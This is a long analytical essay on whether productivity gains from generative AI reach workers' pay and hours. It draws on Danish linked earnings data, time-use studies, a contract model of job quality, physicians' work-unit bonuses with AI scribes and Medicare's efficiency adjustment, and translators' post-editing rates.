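Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how much faster support agents became, but not what the agents earned. In Denmark, the tax authorities collect every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month, and the national statistics office can link those records to surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the linked data to follow people in 11 occupations where they expected chatbots such as ChatGPT to have the earliest effects. The group includes accountants, legal professionals, software developers, marketers, journalists and teachers, most of whom presumably earn a salary.

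### Pay before and after ChatGPT

In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about their use of chatbots and their employers' attitude to it. Where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

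Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who did not, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not. But these gaps already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the chatbots cannot have caused them. Economists had met the same problem with office computers. People who used them earned more in the 1980s, but DiNardo and Pischke showed in 1997 that people who used pencils at work also earned more.

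Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after November 2022. They found almost no difference, and their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day did no better. Workers' own reports agree with the pay records, with 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users saying that chatbots had not affected their pay. Because so few people reported any change, the average is unlikely to hide large raises for some users and large cuts for others.

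A limit of 2% is fairly loose, because the average gain from chatbots was small. If the average user could produce 4% more, roughly what workers' reports of saved time imply, a 2% raise would be half as large as the rise in output. If pay started at 60% of the value of output, pass-through would then be 30% (2 ÷ 4 × 0.6), which the earnings records alone cannot rule out. Heavy users are more informative, because someone who saves an hour of every eight-hour day could produce 14% more, and a proportional raise would be hard to miss.

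A 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated that only 3–7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay. The 2026 version no longer includes this figure among its main findings, so it is an earlier estimate rather than a current result.

### Why rigid pay is not the whole explanation

Salaries change slowly, which could explain why chatbot users got no extra pay. A Danish teacher who prepares lessons faster cannot easily get a raise for it, because central collective agreements set teachers' pay. Software developers and marketers negotiate individually, and they reported the most chatbot use and the largest gains. If rigid pay were the main obstacle, the earnings of chatbot users in these jobs should have risen relative to those of non-users, even if teachers' did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between these groups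 and no statistically significant effect on pay in any occupation.

Most workers in the study negotiate with their employer every year, so many would have had two chances to ask for higher pay by the end of 2024. Earnings in these occupations also varied for other reasons, and the standard deviation of earnings changes among similar workers was about 30 percentage points. Part of this variation comes from people changing their hours or jobs, but its size suggests that at least some workers' pay could change.

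The comparison between occupations could miss a modest raise for developers, because the estimate for them alone is much less precise than the estimate for all users. The records also stop in December 2024, when the tools were far weaker than they are now and some employers were still working out how to use them. Rigid pay may well explain the result for teachers, and it may have delayed raises elsewhere.

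Competition for jobs may also keep pay from rising. Almost anyone can learn to use a chatbot, so a developer who saves an hour a day with one may be no harder to replace than before. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may also accept the same pay because the tool makes their job more pleasant, and that others may overestimate how much time it saves.

Employers also did not visibly use the gain to add or cut jobs. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in total hours, wage bills, hiring or departures. Young workers' share of jobs fell in several of the occupations, as in the United States, but firms that encouraged chatbots did not cause the decline, since the share followed the same path at firms that didn't encourage them.

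### Raises for people who changed occupation

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. By December 2024, the difference averaged about 4% of a full-time job per user. The link was strongest for people entering IT support and, to some extent, office clerk jobs, where newcomers can often choose their own tools. There was no link for teaching and accounting, which require years of training that a chatbot cannot replace.

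The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes employed at both the start and end of the period. About 3 of those points came from moving into higher-paying occupations. As in Makridis and Johnston's American data, moving seems to have paid better than staying. An employer can leave an existing salary alone but has to agree on one with a new hire.

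However, the 12 points don't measure what AI added, because the comparison group consists mostly of people who stayed in their occupation, and people often switch occupations for higher pay. Comparing chatbot users who switched with non-users who also switched would be a better test of the role of chatbots. Causation could also run the other way, since people who have just started an unfamiliar job have more questions to ask a chatbot.

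### Other tasks or a longer break

Pay and recorded hours barely changed, and when Humlum and Vestergaard asked users what they did with the saved time, about 85% said they worked on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the tasks that the chatbot had sped up, perhaps to do them better, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some people used the time in several ways, so the categories overlap.

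Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Across the study, new tasks included correcting AI drafts and writing rules for using the tools. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. The employer gets this work for the same salary, but part of it is a burden created by the technology rather than a gain.

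Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, conclude instead that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure. In a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, about 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, although about half saved little or nothing. Users who saved more time did not report larger increases in output compared with before AI (the correlation was 0.008). On-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work.

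The missing correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Suppose AI makes two people 10% faster. One takes a longer break, so she reports saved time but no extra output. The other keeps working, so he reports extra output but no saved time. Both have become more productive, but their answers do not produce a positive correlation. Errors in people's estimates would also push the correlation towards zero. And 36% of users said their output had fallen, which suggests that some were still learning to use the tools or found the question confusing.

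The rise in leisure is also too small to account for most of the saved time. In a 40-hour week at work, a rise of 1.3 percentage points is 31 minutes. If someone was actively working for 36 of those hours, a 3.8% saving is 82 minutes. The remaining 51 minutes may have gone to other tasks or an earlier finish.

This brings the Korean result closer to the Danish one. The surveys also measured leisure differently. Danish users had to say outright that they spent saved time on breaks, which some may have been reluctant to admit. Korean workers gave their total hours and the hours they actually worked, and the researchers calculated the difference. In both surveys, most of the saved time seems to have gone to other work and a smaller part to leisure.

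Even a small amount of leisure has value to the worker. In the Korean survey, people who saved more time reported a larger improvement in job satisfaction, even if their output had not changed. The effect was modest, as a time saving of 3.8% was associated with a rise of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

### Longer days in American time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI makes people work longer, which neither survey above suggests. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did the previous day in 15-minute steps. The main sample covers about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector.

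Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, then compared hours worked in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, with hours in 2023. Workers in occupations at the 75th percentile of this ranking added 3.75 hours of work a week relative to those at the 25th percentile, and lost about as much leisure. Over the full two decades, the equivalent difference for AI in general was 2.25 hours, or 1.15 hours after accounting for lasting differences between occupations.

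A salaried employee who earns $1,200 for a 40-hour week makes $30 an hour. If the week grows to 43.75 hours and the salary stays the same, this falls to $27.43 an hour, whereas someone paid $30 an hour should earn another $112.50. Jiang and colleagues also found longer hours among hourly workers over the full period, so unpaid overtime by salaried staff cannot fully explain the increase.

They propose that AI makes an hour of work more valuable, which gives both employers and workers a reason to want longer hours. They also find that, among jobs that people could do from home, weekly hours rose by about 2.2 more after 2020 in those more exposed to AI surveillance. The self-employed, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such increase. Where employers had many vacancies relative to their workforce, giving workers better outside options, the increase in hours linked to AI that assists workers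 was 2.9 a week smaller.

The table compares how the researchers measured time.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | Users' answers and official records of hours | Most users did other tasks, and recorded hours did not change |
| Suh and Oh | Korean users' current work and their work before AI | Users' estimates for each of their main tasks | 3.8% less working time, 1.3 points more leisure at work |
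| Jiang and colleagues | US occupations with high and low exposure to AI | Diaries covering one day | 3.75 more hours a week after ChatGPT |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys mostly cover AI's effect on particular tasks, while the diaries cover the whole working day. Someone who finishes a report an hour early can still work a longer day if they take on two more.

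The size of the American increase, 3.75 hours a week, is harder to reconcile with the Danish records, which rule out a change in hours above 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. Those records might miss unpaid overtime, and American employers may find it easier to demand longer hours. But the increase is still a lot to attribute to chatbots in 2023, when only a third of organisations were using generative AI, according to a McKinsey survey cited by Jiang and colleagues. If a third of the workers in exposed jobs accounted for the whole increase, each would have added about 11 hours a week.

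The American study measures exposure to AI rather than its use, so anything else that lengthened the working day in the same occupations in 2023 could explain part of the result. Different people also filled in the diaries each year. The Danish comparison of users and non-users is better evidence on chatbots, but it provides little evidence on monitoring software, which can lengthen the working day even for people who never use chatbots.

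Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, gives another reason why payroll data can miss such changes, which is that some people do extra unpaid work on tasks they enjoy. Suppose a firm pays a designer by the hour for four hours of drawing and four of paperwork. These terms set only a minimum for each task, so they cannot stop the designer from drawing for six hours. The firm may then automate some of the drawing to limit the time spent on it. A salary set for the whole combination of tasks can avoid this problem. In Gans's model, two jobs with the same AI and the same payroll can differ in hours worked and in how people spend them.

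### Employees who hide their AI use

Employees may hide a saved hour for fear of a higher target, as the machinists hid their best methods, and a chatbot is easier to hide than a new way of using a drill. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions to AI language tools, while employees at more than 90% of firms used personal ones for work. Some of those employers surely knew and did not mind, so the figures don't show how much of this unofficial use was secret.

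Employees may also hide their use of AI because they expect less credit for work done with it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. A human resources evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much workers relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and sorted less accurately as a result. Sorting images is much simpler than most salaried work, but these workers tried to look less dependent on AI even with real money at stake.

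Their concern seems justified. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, ran 13 studies in which a total of 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers. Participants consistently paid people less for using AI, including in studies with real payments to gig workers. The penalty persisted when the researchers controlled for the perceived quality of the work. Participants thought AI users had put in less effort and were less responsible for the result.

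These experiments probably overstate the risk to an existing salary. A participant paying a stranger once does not have to worry that the worker will leave, and an employer usually cannot cut a salary because someone used a chatbot. Employers can more easily penalise AI use through bonuses, raises and promotions. WorldatWork, an association for pay and human resources professionals, lists missed promotions and reduced compensation among the possible harms to employees whose AI use becomes visible. In Denmark, users' earnings did not fall behind those of non-users, so if employers penalised AI use before 2025, either the penalty was small on average or they often did not know who used AI.

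Some companies want employees to disclose AI use in more detail. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an IBM toolkit that records how much of a piece of work a chatbot generated and what a person checked. Credit for the checking might reduce the penalty. But Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona, whom the article cites, has found that people who disclose their use of AI lose colleagues' trust. So an employee might do better to say nothing unless everyone has to disclose.

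Hidden AI use can explain why some employers did not reward faster staff, since they could not see the gain. But Danish workers earned no more even when their employer encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them.

### When good enough becomes too easy

An employee with the same salary and an easier job is better off, at least until the employer redesigns the job. Fahn and colleagues model a firm that can see whether a piece of work turned out well but not how carefully the employee did it. They argue that AI can make careful work more expensive for the firm, even though it makes the work easier.

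Suppose a good result is worth 10 to the firm and a bad one nothing. Careful work always produces a good result, while minimal work does so 60% of the time. For the employee, the effort of careful work is as bad as losing 4, and the effort of minimal work is as bad as losing 2. The employee's outside option is worth 0. The firm can withhold pay, such as a bonus, after a bad result, but it cannot fine the employee.

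If the firm pays *w* for a good result, a careful employee is left with *w* − 4 after the cost of effort. Someone who does the minimum is left with 0.6*w* − 2 on average. Careful work is at least as attractive if

*w* − 4 ≥ 0.6*w* − 2, which means *w* ≥ 5.

The firm can therefore pay 5 for careful work and keep 5. If it instead accepted minimal work for a flat wage of 2, the result would be worth 6 on average and the firm would keep 4. The firm prefers careful work, and the employee earns a rent of 1, which is the pay of 5 minus the effort cost of 4.

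Now AI reduces the effort of careful work to 3.5 and that of minimal work to 0.5. If pay stays at 5, a careful employee is left with 1.5 and one who does the minimum with 2.5 (0.6 × 5 − 0.5). To keep the employee careful, the firm would have to raise pay to 7.5 and would keep only 2.5. It can instead get minimal work for 0.5 and keep 5.5.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's cost of careful work | 4 | 3.5 |
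| Employee's cost of minimal work | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 5 | 7.5 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pay needed for minimal work | 2 | 0.5 |
| Firm's profit from minimal work | 4 | 5.5 |

The firm switches to a job that asks for little care and pays 0.5 instead of 5. Its profit rises by 0.5, while the employee loses the rent of 1. The firm's gain is too small to compensate the employee, who therefore has a good reason to resist the change. Their combined value after the cost of effort falls from 6 before AI to 5.5. It would have been 6.5 if the employee had used AI and remained careful.

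A better outside option can help an employee keep the careful job. If the employee could get 3.5 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay 7.5 for careful work even before AI. That is also enough to keep the employee careful after AI is introduced, so pay stays the same and the employee gains 0.5 from reduced effort. Payroll records would show no change, as in Denmark.

With an outside option of 0.8, both sides lose. The firm still switches to minimal work, but it has to pay 1.3 and keeps only 4.7, less than the 5 it made before AI. The employee's gain after effort falls from 1 to 0.8. The firm would rather ban AI, but it may be unable to stop employees from using chatbots on their own. Fahn and colleagues add that the effect can spread through the labour market. If careful jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, outside options get worse, and other firms find it easier to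 switch to minimal work.

### Does AI help more with minimal work?

The increase in the extra effort needed for careful work depends on the assumption that AI saves more effort on minimal work. In the example, it saves 1.5 on minimal work and 0.5 on careful work. Fahn and colleagues point to experiments, including the study of support agents, in which AI mostly helped weaker performers. A chatbot can produce a passable report in a minute, but someone still has to check it for false claims.

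This evidence only partly fits the model. The experiments compare people of different ability, while the model is about how hard the same person chooses to work. A top support agent may handle no more chats than before and still find each one less tiring. AI can also help with careful work, such as testing code or comparing a contract with earlier drafts. If it saved more effort on this checking than on drafting, careful work would cost the firm less.

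If AI instead reduced both effort costs by 1.5, careful work would still require pay of 5 and leave the firm with 5, but the firm would choose minimal work because that would leave it with 5.5. The firm would keep the careful job only if the cost of careful work fell to 2.3 or less, a larger saving than for minimal work. In this example, then, the required pay rises only if AI helps more with minimal work, but the job can get worse even if AI helps equally with both.

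If AI raised the success rate of minimal work above 70%, minimal work would create more total value than careful work at the new effort costs, so the firm would no longer waste value by switching to it. The employee would still lose the higher pay. As AI makes fewer mistakes, the main concern in the model therefore shifts from wasted value to who gets the gain.

Monitoring could preserve the careful job. If the firm could see effort directly, it would pay 3.5 for careful work with AI and keep 6.5, so it would have no reason to drop that job. The surveillance that Jiang and colleagues link to longer days could therefore maintain the quality of the work while removing the employee's rent, the extra pay that used to come with careful work.

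By the end of 2024, neither pay nor hiring had changed in Danish workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, so there was no visible move towards these worse jobs. Fahn and colleagues expect the effect to matter more in the medium to long run, once firms have time to redesign jobs. They predict that incentive pay will fall for people with poor outside options, even if their tasks look the same, and that pay differences within the same job will narrow.

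## Physicians paid by the unit of work

Many American physicians have a contract that automatically pays them more when AI speeds up their work, a kind of contract that few of the Danish office workers are likely to have had. Hospitals and clinics measure physicians' output in *work relative value units* (work RVUs). Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe the usual contract as a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on how many of these units a physician produces.

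Physicians also have a new tool that could raise their output, the AI scribe. They have to write a note about every visit, which takes time away from patients. The scribe records the conversation and drafts the note, and the physician then checks and signs it.

### From a visit to a payment

The units come from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), Medicare gives each service separate units for the physician's work, practice expenses, and malpractice insurance. It adjusts these units for local costs, adds them up, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the *conversion factor*, which was $33.40 for most physicians in 2026.

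A simple office visit of about 15 minutes counts as 1.30 work units, and a complex one of about 45 minutes counts as 2.80. If the simple visit also has 1.30 units for expenses and insurance, Medicare pays for 2.60 units at $33.40 each, or about $87.

Suppose a physician earns a base salary of $200,000, which covers the first 4,000 work units of the year, and then $40 for each additional unit. These figures are invented, and real contracts vary. At 5,000 units, the physician earns $240,000. Suppose also that every patient is on Medicare and that each work unit comes with one other unit. The employer then receives $66.80 per work unit, or $334,000, and has $94,000 left for staff, premises and other costs.

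If an AI scribe raises output by 10%, to 5,500 units, the employer receives another $33,400. The physician gets $20,000 of this. The employer keeps $13,400, which has to cover the cost of the scribe and of any extra visits. Pass-through is 60%, although the physician's total pay rises by only 8.3%.

A physician who produces 3,500 units a year gets nothing from the same 10% increase, because 3,850 units is still below the threshold, and the employer keeps the whole $23,380. The physician who reached 5,500 units could lose the gain later. If the employer raises the threshold to 4,500, pay for 5,500 units drops back to $240,000.

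Physicians who control their own schedules can take the gain as free time instead. Under this contract, they can choose between another 15-minute visit, which pays $52, and going home earlier. The contract also pays more per hour for simple visits. Three take as long as one complex visit but pay $156 instead of $112.

### How much scribes raise output

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared 698 physicians who chose to use an AI scribe with 867 who did not, using records of nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The university reports that scribe users produced 1.81 more units of work a week than non-users, a 5.8% increase, and saw 0.80 more patients a week, a 2.8% increase.

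The university values the extra units at about $3,044 a year in revenue per physician, based on 94 units at Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32.34 each. The physician's share of that revenue depends on the contract, and a physician on a plain salary would get none of it.

Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect at another academic health network. They followed 1,868 physicians between May 2024 and November 2025, while the network introduced a scribe made by Abridge. Physicians got access at different times and did not know the date in advance, so the researchers could compare those who had the scribe with those still waiting for it. They estimate that access raised output by about 35 work units a month, which they describe as roughly 20%. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity.

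A third study, of 8,581 clinicians, found only 1.7% more visits.

There are several reasons to doubt the 20%. Aslim and colleagues put average output before the scribe at 226.8 units a month, and 35 units is 15% of that. The additional visits also explain only part of the 35 units. Six more visits, three complex and three simple, would add about 12. The rest would have to come from procedures, or from visits that moved from the second-highest level to the highest, which a combined count of the two levels would miss. Physicians also used the scribe for an average of only 29 notes a month, so each note would have to add 1.2 units on average, nearly as much as another simple visit.

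Differences in study design don't explain the gap either. At UCSF, physicians chose whether to use the scribe, and those who did may have had the most to gain or already been planning to see more patients. Both possibilities would make the scribe look more effective than it is. Aslim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting everyone with access, including people who never used the scribe, and output was not already rising faster among those about to get access. Including non-users should make the average effect smaller, yet theirs is about three times as large as the UCSF estimate.

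Some of the difference may come from who used the scribe and for how long. Aslim and colleagues' data run seven months later than UCSF's, so their physicians may have had better software and more practice with it. Specialty matters too. After most of a year, primary care physicians used the scribe for 80–100 notes a month, compared with 20–25 for other physicians.

The two studies' estimates are closer for visits than for units. An extra 0.80 visits a week is about 3.5 a month, not far below the five or six in the other network. Most of the difference between the studies is therefore in how many units physicians billed per visit.

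At 15 to 45 minutes each, the 0.80 extra visits take only 12 to 36 minutes a week. If a scribe saves more than that, physicians spend the rest on longer visits, other work or an earlier finish. A bonus for units of work gives them a reason to use the saved time to see more patients, but it doesn't seem to have led UCSF's physicians to add many visits.

### More care or fuller billing

At UCSF, visits rose by 2.8% and units by 5.8%, so about half of the increase in units came from more units per visit. Physicians may have done more in each visit or treated patients with more serious problems. Or the scribe may have recorded details that physicians used to leave out, which let them bill the same care at a higher level. A Jay Holmgren, the study's lead author, said it is still unclear how much of the gain is additional care and how much is a change in coding.

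Aslim and colleagues are more confident, arguing that a fuller note shows the complexity of care the physician actually delivered and so justifies the higher billing. They may well be right, but billing can become more accurate without the physician becoming more productive. Suppose a physician has always given a patient a long, complex visit but written a thin note and billed it as a simple one. With a scribe, the same visit is billed at 2.80 units instead of 1.30. The physician earns another $60 under the example contract, and the patient gets the same care. The extra money comes from insurers and patients, as it would if the employer had raised its prices.

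This makes it hard to say how much of a scribe's gain a physician receives. Pass-through has its usual meaning for the gain from extra visits, but the gain from fuller notes is mostly a transfer from insurers and patients, which the physician and the employer divide according to their contract. Neither Aslim and colleagues nor the UCSF researchers observed physicians' pay, so their results cannot show how physicians and employers divided the money.

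Insurers have a reason to resist if they think they are paying more for the same care. At UCSF, they denied claims from physicians who used scribes at the same rate as claims from other physicians. But insurers can also pay less for complex visits or demand more proof that a visit was complex, and the denial rate would not show either response.

Employers have a reason to raise unit targets once most of their physicians exceed them, but many may not think there is a gain to reclaim. In a survey by the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), which represents medical practices, only 46% of leaders said new AI tools had made their clinicians more productive over the past two years. Physicians Practice's *Physician pay and productivity split for the first time in years* (2026) reports the survey and quotes MGMA's Andy Swanson, who considers AI scribes the clearest success so far.

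### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

On 1 January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also cut work units by 2.5% for most services that it does not price by time, though not in response to scribes. A procedure that used to count for 10 units now counts for 9.75. CMS calls this an *efficiency adjustment*, and it affects roughly 7,700 billing codes.

Physicians get quicker as they gain experience and as technology improves, but Medicare does not revalue every service each year. CMS therefore believes it has been paying for time physicians no longer spend, as a mill owner might believe after buying a faster machine.

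CMS based the 2.5% cut on productivity growth in the wider economy, without measuring how much faster each service had become. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* shows that the cut is the sum of five yearly figures, from 0.2% for 2022 to 0.8% for 2026. These figures come from the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of inflation in the costs of running a practice. The adjustment is a ten-year average of productivity growth across private American businesses outside farming. CMS plans to calculate and apply a new cut every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025).

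One advantage of a general index is that it avoids the ratchet effect. A machinist could prevent a rate cut by working slowly, but no physician can noticeably change a ten-year average for the whole economy. Medicare has traditionally relied on surveys that ask physicians how much work a service takes. CMS complains that few physicians respond and that their estimates often differ from other data. Those who do respond also have a financial reason not to report that they have become faster.

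The drawback is that the index contains no information about particular services, so a procedure that takes as long as it did ten years ago gets the same cut as one that now takes half the time. If AI raises productivity in the rest of the economy, the index will gradually rise, and surgeons will face larger cuts even if AI has not helped them operate.

### The physicians' objections

The cardiologists object that CMS is using the index for something it was not designed to do. Medicare normally subtracts the productivity figure from a yearly increase for rising costs. For 2026, it proposed to raise hospital payments by 3.2% for costs and subtract 0.8% for productivity, for a net increase of 2.4%. Physicians would get the subtraction without an automatic increase for costs.

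Congress gave physicians a one-year increase of 2.5% for 2026. Susan Huang, chief physician executive of the Providence hospital system, told Becker's Hospital Review that physicians subject to the efficiency adjustment would essentially get no raise from it (*Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*). The cut in units has no end date.

Another objection is that CMS has cut some services twice for the same gain, because they had already lost units after recent surveys found that they took less time. The cardiologists also warn that repeated cuts would eventually bring the value of every affected service close to zero. That is true in principle, but at 2.5% every three years, a service would lose only about 22% of its units in 30 years and would take a little over 80 years to lose half.

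In a letter to congressional leaders, 34 medical organisations predicted "severe consequences for physician compensation". The American Medical Association (AMA) wants CMS to base changes on verifiable cost data, and a bipartisan bill would delay the adjustment until 2030.

The cut may not save taxpayers much. Kent explains in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule* that when CMS changes the units for particular services, the law requires it to adjust the conversion factor so that total spending stays nearly the same. Fewer units for procedures should therefore slightly raise the payment for every unit. Much of the money would then move from surgeons and other specialists to physicians who mainly see patients in an office.

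### Who is exempt

Office visits, behavioural health, care management and services on Medicare's telehealth list are exempt from the cut. It most affects physicians who do procedures and diagnostic tests, according to ACOI's *CMS issues Medicare physician fee schedule final rule*. RISE's *6 things to know about the 2026 physician payment final rule* reports that, according to the AMA, the cut applies to 95% of the services physicians provide. The AMA is presumably counting types of service rather than how often each is provided, since office visits make up so much of physicians' work.

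CMS exempts office visits from Medicare's adjustment because it regards them as time-based. A physician paid for time should automatically be paid less for a shorter visit. But the level of an office visit also reflects how complex the patient's problems are. A physician whose scribe saves ten minutes on a complex visit can still bill it as complex, and the adjustment does not reduce that gain.

The efficiency adjustment applies to image reading. KZA's *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) -2.5% Efficiency Adjustment* lists the interpretation of diagnostic images among the services that CMS expects to become more efficient. A radiologist who reads scans faster with AI still earns more if the gain in speed is more than about 2.5%, while one whose employer hasn't bought the software gets fewer units for the same work. In primary care, where physicians use scribes most, the adjustment takes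 back almost none of the gain.

### How the cut reaches a physician's pay

Medicare's payment for a service falls by less than 2.5%, because the cut applies only to work units. Although the AMA estimates that most specialties will lose about 1% of their total reimbursement, a physician's bonus can fall by much more.

Suppose the cut applies to everything the physician in the example does. The same work now counts as 4,875 units instead of 5,000, so the bonus falls 12.5%, from $40,000 to $35,000. The employer loses $4,175 in revenue but saves $5,000 on the bonus. Unless someone changes the contract, the physician bears the whole cut and the employer comes out $825 ahead. Lowering the threshold to 3,875 units would restore the physician's pay.

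A cut to the conversion factor, by contrast, lowers what Medicare pays the employer but doesn't change the number of work units, so the physician's bonus stays the same. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that CMS's final rule reduces the conversion factor for most physicians from $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of this 2.31% reduction to the end of a one-year increase from Congress.

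The table shows how each change would affect the example contract on its own, starting from 5,000 units.

| Change | Physician's pay | Employer's revenue | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | $334,000 | $94,000 |
| Scribe raises units by 10% | $20,000 more | $33,400 more | $13,400 more |
| Employer raises the threshold to 4,500 units | $20,000 less | No change | $20,000 more |
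| Medicare cuts work units by 2.5% | $5,000 less | $4,175 less | $825 more |
| Medicare cuts the conversion factor to $32.63 | No change | $7,700 less | $7,700 less |

CMS plans to repeat the cut, called an efficiency adjustment, every three years, so the next one would be due in 2029. CMS's summary of its July 2026 proposal for 2027 lists no second adjustment, which fits that schedule.

The 2027 rule does contain another efficiency-based cut, which affects office visits. When a physician sees a patient and performs a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two, because CMS considers some of the work duplicated. A $90 visit on the same day as a $150 procedure will bring in $72. CMS had originally proposed a 50% reduction. The American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary*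 (2026) objects that the most affected procedures already have lower values to allow for the overlap. Cardiologists made the same complaint of double cutting about the efficiency adjustment.

### Higher pay for fewer units

Physicians' median pay rose in 2025, though it should have fallen if contracts alone determined it. MGMA's data on more than 245,900 physicians and other clinicians show that work units fell in 16 of 23 common specialties and patient visits fell in all 23. Median pay still rose by 2.23% in primary care, 2.90% in surgical specialties and 1.79% in other specialties. Consumer prices rose by 2.70%, so only surgeons' median pay rose after inflation, by about 0.2%.

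In the example, a physician whose output falls by 5%, to 4,750 units, would earn $230,000. To give that physician a 2.23% raise instead, the employer would have to add about $15,400 to the base salary or change the bonus.

Employers seem to have made changes like these because physicians are hard to replace. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and a third of practices told MGMA that a physician had retired or left in the past year because of burnout. Swanson advises practices not to deduct Medicare's 2.5% cut from starting salaries, because a good candidate could go elsewhere. The option to work elsewhere can therefore protect a physician's pay from a cut that the contract would otherwise pass on.

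Scarcity may not be the only reason pay and output diverged. Swanson warns against reading too much into one year, and a median can rise because the sample changed. Physicians are also passing simpler cases to nurse practitioners and other clinicians, and employers may pay more for the harder work that remains. But units per visit stayed about the same, so greater complexity did not make up for fewer visits.

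The same figures suggest that scribes had not yet changed billing much nationally. Much fuller billing should have raised units per visit, unless something else was pushing them down. The number of visits also fell, even though the scribe studies found small increases, so other changes, such as shifting simpler cases to other staff, must have had a larger effect.

It is unclear how long employers can keep raising pay while output falls. Eighty percent of practices say Medicare pays them less than it costs to provide care, and Swanson expects a "breaking point". Scribes could help by raising revenue per physician and making the job pleasant enough that fewer people leave. But if scribes let each physician see many more patients, they would also ease the shortage, making it harder for physicians to resist a higher unit target.

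## Translators and lawyers: billing by the word and by the hour

Freelance translators usually charge a piece rate, by the word, so a translator who works faster with AI should earn more. But translators agree on a price for each job, so a client can offer a lower rate on the next order. A hospital, by contrast, has to change a contract before it can cut a physician's bonus. Most lawyers charge by the hour, so a lawyer who works faster sends a smaller bill.

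### From translating to correcting

Many freelance translators get their work through agencies. Agencies used to send the original text and pay for each word in it. For many jobs, they now run the text through translation software first and send the freelancer the machine's draft to correct, along with the original. This work is called *post-editing*, and agencies pay less per word for it because they expect it to go faster.

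Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland, mostly during 2024, for *Lost in compensation* (2025). Belgian agencies paid a median of 9 euro cents a word for translation and 5 cents for post-editing, or about 55% as much. Actual payments are often lower because most agencies also pay less for text that repeats earlier work.

The Belgian agencies' average rate for translation has stayed at about 10 cents a word since 2018, although consumer prices in Belgium have risen by more than a fifth. An agency can leave that rate unchanged and still nearly halve what it pays for a document by sending it out for post-editing instead.

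Subtitlers have reported larger cuts. Petr Čermoch, who translates television programmes into Czech, says in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, says agencies in her field cut their rates by about half. These are two people's accounts, but the second is close to the Belgian median.

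Lancashire's spinners resisted rate cuts with a price list that covered a whole district. Freelancers would struggle to do the same because the law treats them as separate businesses. Girletti and Lefer note that competition authorities often discourage professional associations from even giving guidance on rates. Many of the translators they surveyed said agencies' rates were not negotiable. Holding back output to avoid the ratchet effect would not help much either, since an agency can judge how long post-editing takes from the work of many other freelancers.

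Translation agencies don't necessarily keep what they save. In the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, half of the language companies said AI had directly hurt their business because clients sent them less work or pushed down the price of post-editing.

### How fast a post-editor has to work

To earn the same per hour after a rate cut, a translator has to multiply their speed by the old rate divided by the new one. At the Belgian medians, this is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8 times the old speed. Čermoch would have to subtitle 3.3 times as fast (5 ÷ 1.5). If a 40-minute episode used to take him ten hours and earn him $200, it now earns him $60, and he has to finish it in three hours to keep the same hourly pay.

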